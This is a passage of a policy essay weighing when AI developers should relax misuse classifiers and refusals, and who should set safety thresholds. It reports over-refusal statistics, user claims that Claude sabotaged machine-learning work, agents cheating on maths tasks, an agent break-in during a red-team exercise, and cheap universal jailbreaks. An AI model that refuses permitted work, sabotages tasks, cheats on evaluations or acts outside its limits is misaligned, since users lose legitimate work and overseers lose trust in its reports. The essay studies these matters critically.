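Anthropic may still have been right to loosen the classifier. The launch version was so broad that much of what it blocked was almost certainly harmless, and a careful rewrite could release most of that at very little risk. The company may also have measured the catch rates and kept them private to avoid showing attackers where the classifier is weak. But it could have published one overall rate for each version without revealing which requests got through.

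### Help that attackers can get elsewhere

A developer can also argue that its safeguard achieves little because attackers have alternatives. Bianco makes this argument about cybersecurity, pointing out that attackers can use open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which refuse much less than the leading American models. They can also remove the safety training from a model they have downloaded. He adds that state-sponsored groups banned by companies did move to models on their own computers.

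Recent attacks give this some support. Il Foglio reports that attackers with suspected links to China used open-source tools, including the agent program OpenClaw, to take more than 2,500 personnel files from Taiwanese government systems in July. *ARTEX AI hacking tool suspected in CIA, NGA and ODNI breach* (YAC News, 2026) reports that US investigators suspect intruders used ARTEX, an open-source AI hacking tool, to breach a system shared by several intelligence agencies. But open-source tools like these can often run on commercial models, so these cases don't establish that the attackers used open-weight models.

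The UK's AI Security Institute has estimated that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cybersecurity. If that lag holds, open models should reach the level of Fable 5, released in June 2026, between October 2026 and January 2027. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were both out by mid-November 2026, according to Zvi's *AI #195*. At the same lag, open models would not match them until about March to June 2027.

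A lag of this size supports loosening safeguards on what older models could already do, but not on the newest abilities. It also means that safeguards on a new model give defenders only a few months before most attackers have the same abilities. But the lag is an average, and it can vary widely between tasks. An open model might match a six-month-old closed model at finding simple flaws but be much worse at combining several into one attack. Before a developer relaxes the rule for a kind of request, it should test such requests on open models and compare the answers with its own model's.

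Even when a large open model is available, running it takes hardware and some skill, and a less capable attacker may give up instead. In *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident*, Simeon Campos (simeon_c, 2026) observes that highly sophisticated attackers have been getting around Anthropic's safeguards to use Claude Code. He takes this as a sign that the safeguards don't achieve much. Their effort also suggests that these attackers found Claude Code more useful than the open alternatives.

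Campos proposes a test in which Anthropic and OpenAI would each work out what share of recent critical cyber incidents involved its own models, then double the figure to estimate the share for all closed models. If the result were above 50%, he would remove the cyber safeguards that developers train into the models. But a high share could equally be a reason to strengthen them. The test leaves out attacks that the safeguards prevented. If closed models featured in 60 of 100 serious incidents, the result would be 60% whether the safeguards had prevented 240 more such incidents or only two.

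Open models also help defenders, which weakens the argument for loosening safeguards. Hugging Face, for example, finished its investigation with GLM-5.2. If an open model gives an attacker 80% of what the closed model would, L falls by 80%, but if it gives a blocked defender 80% as well, B falls by the same proportion and the blocking threshold hardly moves. The argument therefore depends on whether attackers can switch models more easily than defenders. Bianco thinks they can, because most security teams rely on a cloud provider and can't change models during a crisis. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it.

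Developers can also cite each other's models to justify loosening safeguards. Suppose three companies have equally capable models with strict safeguards. The first to loosen them adds a real risk. The second can then argue that attackers already have access to the first company's model, and the third can cite both. Each later decision seems to add no risk, although the three companies might have kept these capabilities from most attackers if none had loosened its safeguards. Companies that release open-weight models can use the same reasoning, and nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded.

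Developers who justify looser safeguards by citing help available elsewhere can avoid some circularity by counting only help that nobody can withdraw, such as open-weight models already in circulation. They should leave out a competitor's hosted model, because the competitor could tighten its safeguards next week. The baseline of available help could still rise over time, but a developer could no longer cite a competitor's lax safeguards on a hosted model to justify loosening its own.

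The argument is much weaker in biology, at least for Fable 5. Anthropic says the model could give a malicious user capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". As long as the company believes that, it can't also argue that blocking dual-use biology achieves little because of open models. The British estimate covers only cybersecurity, so it doesn't support the argument in biology.

### What a clean record shows

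A long period without known misuse is stronger evidence for loosening safeguards when the developer has checked more conversations. If a fraction p of conversations is harmful, the chance that n randomly chosen conversations include no harmful ones is (1 − p)^n, or approximately e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so a developer that checks n randomly chosen conversations and finds no misuse can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n.

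To show that fewer than one conversation in a million is harmful, a developer would have to check about three million and find no harmful ones. At one minute each, that would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person. Only an automated reviewer could check that many, and it would miss some harmful conversations.

If the reviewer recognises only a fraction d of harmful conversations, the limit rises to 3/(d × n). A reviewer that catches one in ten harmful conversations would have to check 30 million conversations to support the same claim. For attackers who disguise their work as ordinary research, d might be close to zero, so a clean record of any length would provide almost no evidence that such attacks are rare.

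Anthropic found no clear malicious use in its contractors' 133 million unfiltered exchanges, but this is less reassuring when counted by person than by exchange. If the review missed nothing and the exchanges were independent, the rate of malicious use would be below about one in 44 million exchanges. But only about 50,000 people wrote them, and someone who means no harm in one exchange usually means none in the next, so the exchanges weren't independent. Counting people instead gives an upper limit of 3 in 50,000, or about one person in 17,000. At that rate, a service with 10 million users could have up to 600 attackers, or 6,000 if the review caught only one attacker in ten. Contractors who rate answers for money may also differ from the public in how many of them mean harm.

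A model may have no record of misuse because of its safeguards, so the record may not last if the developer loosens them. Some attackers try once, are refused and leave. Il Foglio reports that the North Korean group Kimsuky installed models on its own computers, where no company can read its prompts. Such groups might come back if a stronger model became easier to use.

A more useful review would examine the requests the new rule would release. A developer that keeps records of blocked requests can run the proposed classifier on them, take a random sample of those it would now allow, and ask experts to read them. If the experts read 10,000 and find none harmful, the true rate among the released requests is probably below 3 in 10,000. If the change releases 85,000 requests a day, as in the earlier example, up to about 25 could still be harmful, more than the ten the example assumed there were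 in total. A sample of this size could reveal a bad mistake in the new classifier, but it couldn't show that the loosening was safe if L is very large.

### Does misuse training make agents behave badly?

Campos offers a different reason to loosen safeguards. He argues that training a model to resist every attempt at misuse also changes its other behavior. Users keep inventing new jailbreaks, so developers train models to be extremely suspicious. The models then become suspicious of anything near the forbidden topics and may start to work against honest users. He also connects this with "Omohundro drives", Steve Omohundro's argument that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. If Campos is right, strict safeguards against misuse increase another danger, and the decision rule leaves out some of the harm caused by blocking.

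Campos bases the claim on a recent incident involving his cofounder and a swarm of AI agents. By his account, the agents' behaviour amounted to "Sorry Davidad, I'm afraid I can't do that", an allusion to the computer that defies an astronaut in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. His post on the trade-off doesn't identify the model, the task or the agents' instructions, and it includes no logs. It therefore doesn't establish whether the agents deceived anyone, took drastic action or only refused. Nor does it rule out other causes, such as a classifier that interrupted the work or an instruction that the agents misunderstood. Campos calls the incident a direct consequence of the guardrails, but he offers no test of this interpretation.

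The contest data from Campbell and colleagues supports the first part of his argument. The models refused legitimate work that resembled harmful work, and they refused more often when a defender mentioned having permission. On average, they had also refused 32.7% of the ten requests closest in meaning to a refused request, compared with 12.3% for an answered one. This fits the idea that caution spreads from harmful topics to neighbouring ones. But the study didn't test whether the models would secretly work against the user or try to gain power, which are both very different from openly declining a request.

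Some users report something closer to sabotage. Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*, quotes the developer Pietro Schirano, who claimed in November that Claude models "try to sabotage the work at every stage" of machine-learning research. He now sends such work to other companies' models. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company doesn't degrade answers about AI research when the model is in use, but that it had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training. Users find it hard to tell obstruction from incompetence, because a model that has lost a skill can look obstructive. These complaints therefore don't show that safety training made the model hostile.

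Campos also points out that many recent incidents have involved cybersecurity or tests of cyber skills. But companies give agents hacking tools and reward them for breaking into things in those settings, so incidents would cluster there even if misuse training had no effect.

The best-known incident counts against the claim that misuse training makes models behave badly. According to Bianco, OpenAI had deliberately removed the model's guardrails for the July exercise that ended in the break-in at Hugging Face. Qubit's *A bíró, aki ott sem volt* (2026) attributes the agents' behaviour to faulty test tasks and to training that taught them never to give up. Earlier safety training may still have contributed, since removing guardrails for a test might not undo everything the model had learned from it. Agents have also misbehaved on tasks unrelated to any forbidden topic. *Import AI 472* (Clark,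 2026) describes a group of Google DeepMind agents that began cheating, and then counter-cheating, when set to solve maths problems. Misuse training clearly isn't needed to produce bad behaviour, though it could still make it worse.

Campos proposes experiments that could settle more of this. In one, researchers would give a model some tasks closely related to cybersecurity, some less related and some plainly unrelated, and measure how often it acts against the user. He predicts that misbehaviour will rise steeply as tasks get close to cybersecurity. That result alone wouldn't support his explanation, because those tasks also offer more opportunities and incentives to misbehave.

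A better version would compare two copies of a model that differ only in misuse training. Suppose the trained copy misbehaves in 6% of cyber tasks and 1% of unrelated ones. If the other copy's rates are 5% and 1%, the training accounts for one percentage point of the 6%, and the nature of the tasks accounts for most of the rest. If the other copy misbehaves in 1% of both, Campos is right. Outside researchers could run the simple version, but they would probably need a developer's help with this one, since they can't retrain a closed model from an earlier stage.

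Campos suspects, less confidently, that classifiers outside the model could have a similar effect, because a triggered filter may end an agent's run. A classifier can't change a model's parameters by itself, so it could shape the model's behaviour only if the developer also used it during training or the agent learned about it while working. He suggests comparing models with no filters, mild filters and strict filters.

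His current best guess is that developers should remove most cyber safeguards, including filters that end an agent's run, and help companies improve their defences. In biology, he would keep the classifiers but remove the training that changes the model's values. He wants experiments first, however, and thinks the best policy probably lies between the extremes. The evidence so far justifies running the experiments but not removing the safeguards. If the results supported his view, developers could move some of the protection from the model's training to outside classifiers, which would be a smaller step than giving up that protection altogether.

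### What a case for loosening should report

A proposal to loosen a safeguard should at least show what happened to the harmful requests. The figures below are invented, but a developer could publish similar ones without revealing any individual prompt.

| Measure | Old classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful test requests caught | 1,980 of 2,000 | 1,976 of 2,000 |
| Time experts needed to find a universal jailbreak | 60 hours | 25 hours |
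| Benign biology requests passed to a weaker model, general public | 40% | 4% |
| Benign biology requests passed to a weaker model, professional biologists | 70% | 60% |

The catch rate hardly changes, from 99.0% to 98.8%. But with 2,000 test requests, the true miss rate could have stayed at about 1% or nearly doubled, so the developer should publish the number of tests with the percentages. The second row is more worrying because experts needed less than half the time to beat the new classifier, perhaps because of its smaller safety margin. The fixed set of requests didn't reveal this. One search for each version is weak evidence, so the developer should repeat the search with several teams before deciding.

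The choice of test requests can easily determine the result. A developer should give both classifiers the same requests and keep those requests out of the training data. Some requests should disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, because a test with only blunt questions about weapons would miss the threat that Anthropic built its strict classifier to stop. Outside experts could write some of the requests, making it harder for the company to choose a test it knew it would pass.

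The last two rows show that in this example the public gets nearly all the benefit, while the biologists, who may have the most valuable uses for the model, get very little. That could be a good reason to loosen the general classifier only slightly and put more effort into vetting biologists.

The developer should also name the results that would make it restore the old safeguard, and who has the authority to do so. It might restore the safeguard if the loosened version caught fewer than 98% of harmful requests in a monthly test, if outside testers found a universal jailbreak in less than 20 hours, or if it traced one serious case of misuse to a request that the old classifier would have blocked. If the developer keeps the old classifier ready, it can switch back quickly. Restoring refusals that it has trained out of a model takes longer, because it has to retrain and retest the model. This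 is a practical reason to loosen classifiers first and to be slower about loosening trained refusals, the change Campos wants most.

Releasing a change to a small group of users first limits the damage from a mistake, but it doesn't quickly show that the change is safe. In the earlier example, ten harmful biology requests arrive each day. If the developer gives the new classifier to a random 1% of users, that group will send about three harmful requests in a month. The developer would soon know whether those users were happier, but its monitoring might not detect any of the three requests, even if the classifier missed them all.

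## Should thresholds be fixed in advance, and who should set them?

A developer that decides in advance which test result would make it restore an old classifier has committed to a rule. Frontier safety frameworks began as rules of this kind on a larger scale. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes a version in which a company whose model reaches a capability threshold delays release, or even development, until the required safeguards are in place. People who disagree about how soon dangerous models will arrive can still agree on such a rule, because companies have to do little until one arrives.

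Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023 and has since given up much of the if-then form. In November 2026, its chief executive asked Congress to write capability thresholds into law.

### Rules and judgement

The main argument for fixing a threshold early is that people judge badly when money depends on the answer. By the time a model is ready for testing, the company has paid to train it, and a rival may be weeks from releasing something similar. Staff who must then decide whether a worrying score is high enough to act on have a strong incentive to decide that it isn't. If the company set the threshold a year earlier, it can't ignore the result without openly breaking its word. Anthropic says its first policy had this effect, leading it to develop classifiers against weapons requests to meet a standard it had set itself.

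The pressure has probably grown since then. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 and raised $81 billion, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But investors don't always punish caution. Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on the day it announced the training delay, though that is only one day's trading.

A defender of discretion can reply that pressure to release a model can affect rules as well as judgement. A company can rewrite its threshold or interpret an unclear result in its own favour. A rule the company controls makes such changes slower and more visible but can't prevent them.

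Fixed rules also let outsiders check whether a company followed them, and rivals can copy them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, which would have been difficult if Anthropic had only promised to use good judgement. But checking that a company followed its rules doesn't show whether they were strict enough, and a rival can copy a framework's format while setting weaker requirements.

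One argument for discretion is that a company may fix a score in 2023 and find by 2026 that every model passes or that the test measures the wrong thing. Following a fixed number can also be less cautious than using judgement. Claude Opus 4 fell just short of Anthropic's uplift threshold in the weapons-planning trial, so the company would have released the model with ordinary safeguards if it had relied on that number alone.

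The best approach is to fix the definition of a dangerous capability in advance and let the tests for it change. OpenAI did this with Astra when it replaced the security flaws in ExploitBench with newer ones but kept its definition of Critical capability. A company can also fix the burden of proof. Anthropic's 2025 policy required stronger safeguards unless the company could show that a model was far enough below the threshold, and that rule would still work with completely different tests.

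Companies can also game a fixed threshold. Suppose a model's true ability is exactly at the threshold, so that it has an even chance of scoring below it on any one version of the test. A company that tries five versions and reports only the lowest score has a 97% chance of getting a score below the threshold, if the results are independent. This is a good reason to choose the test and the tester in advance and to keep some of the questions secret. It is a weaker argument for relying on discretion instead, since a company willing to pick the test that suits it could also interpret the results to suit itself.

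The hardest objection to answer is that a rule fixed in advance still binds companies if it turns out to be mistaken. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warns that premature regulation, or even premature pressure to follow voluntary standards, could be ill-conceived and obstruct progress. But waiting until researchers understand the risks properly could take decades. He therefore wants companies to release rough commitments early and keep improving them, as they would a product. He thinks critics should worry less about how rigorous a framework is and more about how often the company revises it and whether the company resolves the open questions it listed.

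That is sensible advice for a company that revises its rules because it has learned something, but outsiders have trouble telling such a company from one that revises them because they have become inconvenient. One remedy would be to apply each revision only to models whose training starts after it, so that no company could relax a threshold for a model it is waiting to sell.

### What Anthropic did with its rules

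In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to follow a fixed procedure if a model reached an evaluation threshold. For example, the threshold for autonomous behaviour was success on at least half of a set of tasks. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this with a process in which staff would write a Capability Report arguing that a model was still far enough below the relevant threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would decide whether the argument succeeded, then share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead.

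Critics objected that two executives with strong reasons to release models now used their personal judgement to decide when safeguards were required, whereas a test result had previously triggered them. Defenders pointed out that the old policy had not fully specified its tests either, and that the executives could only accept or reject a case that staff had already made. The critics were right about who decided, but the change was smaller than it looked because Anthropic had probably always relied on judgement.

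The next May, the executives had to make such a decision about Claude Opus 4 and chose the stricter safeguards. That counts in favour of discretion, though it was an easy test. Anthropic says it could add those protections at reasonable cost, so it could be cautious and still release the model.

With the same release, Anthropic also broke a 2023 promise to define its next safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company released Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having defined ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy did include capability thresholds for ASL-4, but the company had also promised detailed tests that would warn of those thresholds, and the policy had no such tests. The main list of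 policy changes did not mention the dropped promise, although a marked-up copy linked from the same page did.

In October 2024 Anthropic repeated its central pledge not to train or deploy models without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. It dropped that pledge in version 3 of the policy, in February 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

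Anthropic gave three reasons. Test results were too ambiguous to show when a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, so they were unlikely to act if a model crossed one. And one company could not meet the highest safety levels alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. The company could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but said this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

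The last reason is an odd one for giving up a pledge to pause. The pledge mattered most if a company could not build adequate safeguards, and Anthropic dropped it on learning that this was likely. To defend that decision, the company has to argue that stopping alone would do little good. Amodei argues that Anthropic can move other companies towards better practices, and that it has more influence over them when it leads the field. If he is right, a pause could reduce Anthropic's influence somewhat without making the world much safer. But every developer that believes it is more careful than its rivals can use this argument to justify never stopping.

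In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Thezvi writes that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Thezvi reads the new policy as a plan rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change any of it at any time, and concludes that the public has to trust the company. Thezvi thinks the parts most likely to matter are the regular Risk Reports, the Roadmap and the points at which senior executives, the board or the trust can veto a large advance. Thezvi also says that if Anthropic doesn't at least match the rules it recommends for everyone, this will be a marker, in a phrase credited to Peter Wildeford, that its experiment in governing itself has largely failed.

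In November 2026, Anthropic chose to delay the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, although no published rule required it to. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic has not said what would satisfy it, so outsiders have no standard for checking that decision.

### When a rival is less careful

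Several companies' frameworks include an exception for when a competitor takes fewer precautions. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) compares these clauses for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. At least six of the thirteen organisations that had published a framework by October 2025 referred to comparisons with competitors, some more openly than others.

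| Company | What its framework allowed or implied in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. It would then argue for US regulation. |
| OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a High or Critical model without comparable ones, provided this did not meaningfully increase overall risk. |
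| Google DeepMind | It could adjust security levels for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security. |
| Meta | It counted a threat as critical only if the threat would not occur without "this particular model". |
| Microsoft | It measured uplift against other available tools, including open-weight models. |
| Amazon | It measured uplift against public research and existing tools, which might include other models. |

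Two of these texts are out of date, because Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026 and Meta replaced its framework in April. OpenAI is now rewriting the document that contains its clause. Anthropic had already broadened its clause once. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency" in which a reckless developer threatened imminent global catastrophe, but a year later it covered any case in which a developer was about to pass a threshold with weaker safeguards.

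The reasoning behind the clauses is that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if attackers can use another. To apply this reasoning honestly, a company would have to establish that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards would not add to the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can establish any of this reliably. Anthropic could not tell for certain whether its own Opus 4 had passed a threshold, and it would know much less about a rival's model. Companies also keep some safeguards secret, so a rival's safeguards may look weaker than they are.

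Total risk may rise even if the comparison is correct. An attacker could combine two models with slightly different strengths. Some harms, such as harm from bad medical advice, also grow with the number of users, whichever company's model they use.

OpenAI adds that it would announce any adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Both conditions help, but the second only requires OpenAI to be more protective than its least careful competitor. FAR.AI spent about $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5. If that model counted as comparably dangerous, OpenAI could give up most of its protection and still meet the second condition.

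European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they do so to keep safety from declining. Under a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, a new system must be at least as safe overall as the current state of the art. Williams and colleagues point out that the AI version of this comparison would sound strange in aviation, where an airline would have to ask a regulator for weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

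### Stating an acceptable risk instead

Nuclear and aviation regulators start by deciding how likely a disaster is allowed to be. In the United States, nuclear regulators use a benchmark of about one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. Aviation regulators want each kind of failure that could destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. The operator or manufacturer then has to show that its design meets the target, and may choose how.

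A similar limit for AI would cover refusals and access as well as capabilities, which is a large advantage. Suppose a regulator allowed a model to add at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a catastrophic attack, and attackers sent it 3,650 harmful requests a year. If each answered request had a 1 in a million chance of leading to an attack, the safeguards would have to stop about 73% of the requests. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, they would have to stop about 99.7%. The developer could meet the limit with better classifiers, stricter vetting or a weaker model.

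The example also shows why developers have mostly avoided such limits. The required catch rate depends on a number nobody has measured. Anthropic's estimate of the risk from novel biological weapons runs from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. If the law allowed 1 in 1,000, the low end would be 20 times below the limit and the high end 20 times above it, so Anthropic could claim to comply and its critics could claim it didn't.

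A company can test a model against a capability threshold before release without estimating how many people want to make weapons. But whoever sets the threshold still decides how much risk is acceptable. A company that adds strong safeguards only when a model can "meaningfully help a novice" has accepted the risk from models that help novices a little, without saying how large that risk is.

Regulators could choose a level of risk they are willing to accept and work back to the capabilities and safeguards that would probably keep a model below it. The resulting limits would be rough, but other people could at least argue about the assumptions behind them. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) recommends similar limits, with safety margins to allow for uncertainty.

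### Who could judge

Setting a threshold, deciding whether a model has reached it and choosing which requests to block are separate jobs that suit different people. The developer knows its model best and can act within hours, so it is well suited to adjusting classifiers day to day. But it is a poor choice for setting the threshold, because how much risk the public should bear is a question of values. The developer's staff have no special expertise on that question, and they have a large financial interest in the answer.

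Newman and colleagues illustrate this argument with Google's 2025 announcement that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. Google deserved credit for telling people, but it alone had chosen the threshold, judged whether the model had crossed it and decided what to do next. Regulators don't let food and drug companies make all of those decisions alone. Newman and colleagues would give governments, academics and civil society a part in setting thresholds. They don't count industry groups as independent because the leading developers provide nearly all of those groups' funding. This process would be slower, but the delay matters less for setting the acceptable level of risk than for the tests, because that level shouldn't change with every new model.

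Outside evaluators are better suited to deciding whether a model has reached the level. By October 2026, METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio were working with Anthropic as evaluators. METR's researchers used internal data and staff interviews to estimate that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. No outsider could have worked that out from published documents. But thezvi reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories have not given evaluators the full "employee-like" access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. The evaluators also have no power to stop a release.

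An auditor with legal duties would be in a stronger position, but someone has to pay it. Under a draft law that Anthropic has shown to members of Congress, developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. A developer could still choose evaluators known for leniency, unless the government assigned the evaluators.

Only governments can bind every company, including those that would never volunteer. They can also make poor decisions quickly, as the export controls on Fable 5 arguably showed in June. The AI entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), complains that plans for a government veto include pages on controlling AI but nothing on controlling the officials. He also expects large companies to write the rules in their own favour. Two proposals in Washington deal with control of officials very differently: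 the FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in July (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026), and Anthropic's draft bill (CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*).

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses developers | Independent organisations licensed by the Commerce Department | Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, who must report an imminent risk within 72 hours |
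| What justifies stopping a model | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | A foreseeable and imminent danger that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control will cause over $1 billion in damage or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt |
| Who can stop it | The commerce secretary | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |

A judge would have asked for evidence in June before taking Fable 5 away from everyone, and would probably have asked whether weaker models could do the same things. That is a benefit, but the drawback is that Anthropic's draft puts the burden of proof on the government, whereas its 2025 policy put it on the company. A model would stay available unless officials could show that catastrophe was imminent. Most test results neither show that catastrophe is imminent nor prove that a model is safe, so the burden of proof would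 decide more cases than the figures of $1 billion and 50 people.

Those figures measure how bad the harm would be, not how likely it must be. A judge would still have to decide whether a 1% chance of a $10 billion attack counts as an imminent risk. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents AI companies have recently disclosed came near that scale. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, wrote on X that the draft was "pretty reasonable" and went beyond what other leading laboratories had done, but was weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

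The draft is also more cautious about government power than Amodei's public argument a few months earlier. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he wrote in June that AI models should pass technical inspections before release, as aircraft do, and that an agency should be able to block any that pose unacceptable risks.

### What existing laws require

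The laws passed so far mostly require companies to publish their own rules. Anthropic says that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice all require frontier developers to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Developers can follow the Code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. The Decoder includes Illinois's SB 315 in the same group of transparency bills.

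California requires somewhat more than publishing a framework. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, published before the bill passed, developers would have to disclose risk analyses, report security incidents within 15 days, share internal assessments confidentially and protect whistleblowers, or face possible fines.

These laws let each company set its own threshold. California's contains a figure, and The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes that Anthropic's draft uses a similar one. But California's figure defines which disasters a framework must address, not how likely they are allowed to be. A developer could set a lax threshold, publish it and comply. The European code also leaves room for competitor clauses. Williams and colleagues find that it seems to let companies compare themselves with open models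 when deciding how well to protect a model from theft, but that it is unclear whether they may do so for misuse safeguards.

Publication requirements can also lead a company to write a second set of documents. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for laws such as SB 53 and keeps it alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Thezvi takes this as proof that a company will, if necessary, write one version for the law and another that it actually uses.

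### The proposals of 30 November 2026

OpenAI and Amodei each proposed shared limits on the same day. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and these limits could rise as safety techniques improve. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI concedes that interpreting such standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment".

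It wants to base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Log-perplexity is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so a lower number means better predictions. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki puts log-perplexity at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token rose from about 37% with GPT-3.5 to more than 45% with recent models. He argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from progress on this measure, so a limit on it could apply before anyone knew what a new model could do.

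A company can't easily dispute a perplexity score it has measured itself, which makes a perplexity limit attractive, but perplexity leaves out much of what makes a model dangerous. According to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. Thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Between those releases, OpenAI began rating its models High for biology, so a perplexity limit that allowed GPT-4 would also have allowed, or very nearly allowed, models with that rating.

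Scores are also hard to compare across companies, because companies use different test data and split text into tokens differently. Pachocki thinks developers could solve this by being more open. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* adds that he set no initial limit or date. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing a Reuters report, says he also did not specify which milestone would let developers pass the limit, how that milestone would be measured or who would verify it.

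Even with those details, OpenAI's plan would not determine what a model may answer. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so their perplexity before any safeguards is the same. A developer therefore could not use a perplexity limit to decide whether to release such a model to the public with classifiers in place or only to trusted defenders. OpenAI wants the standards to minimise misuse by third parties, but its criteria for passing the first threshold would concern monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing.

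Amodei's plan addresses the question more directly. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must slow their progress so that work on preventing harm can keep up. The second part turns this argument into five principles for legislation, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises. Developers would have to assess risks before they train advanced models or use them internally. Government agencies or testers they license would examine the models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Evaluators would work inside the companies. A powerful new model might have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to develop its successors. Finally, the law would allow "blocking the training or deployment" of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

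Amodei is asking Congress to require something that his company, Anthropic, gave up in February. A law would remove two of Anthropic's reasons for giving it up, because the government would take part and rivals would also have to comply. But officials would face the same ambiguous test results that Anthropic did, so Congress would have to decide whether such results count for or against the developer.

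He also wants a federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they follow the rules. This is in tension with Anthropic's October draft, which would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Thezvi supports the principles but doubts that they can constrain companies yet, because a company could write an empty risk report or pass an easy test. Representative Greg Casar objects that slowing down is not enough and wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

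Mandatory testing could cover safeguards as well as capabilities. A licensed tester could attack a developer's classifiers and refuse to clear the model until they blocked, say, 99% of harmful requests. That would partly settle which requests models refuse, but it could also push every developer towards blocking too much. In the earlier example with ten million requests, raising the catch rate from 95% to 99% meant blocking ten times as many benign requests. A tester who would be blamed for an attack, but not for delaying a biologist's work by a month, would nearly always ask for the stricter setting. A law that set a minimum catch rate would therefore also need to limit false positives, preferably with a separate limit for the professions whose benign requests are blocked most often. Neither proposal, as published or reported, includes a limit on false positives.

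Freedom Bunker, a weaker source than the news agencies, reports that Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it is better at flagging misuse. If the report is right, this is the only measure announced that day that makes release depend directly on misuse safeguards, though Anthropic would still decide for itself what counts as better.

Neither plan covers who should get access to what the public can't use. Anthropic touched on this in an October letter to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, described in CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*. The company opposes requiring "kill switches" that shut down a whole model, and would rather disable a single AI agent or cut off a particular customer. That would spare other users what they went through in June. But lawmakers who adopted the idea would have to decide who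 could order a cut-off and where the customer could appeal, which the users who lost Daybreak Blue in August never found out.
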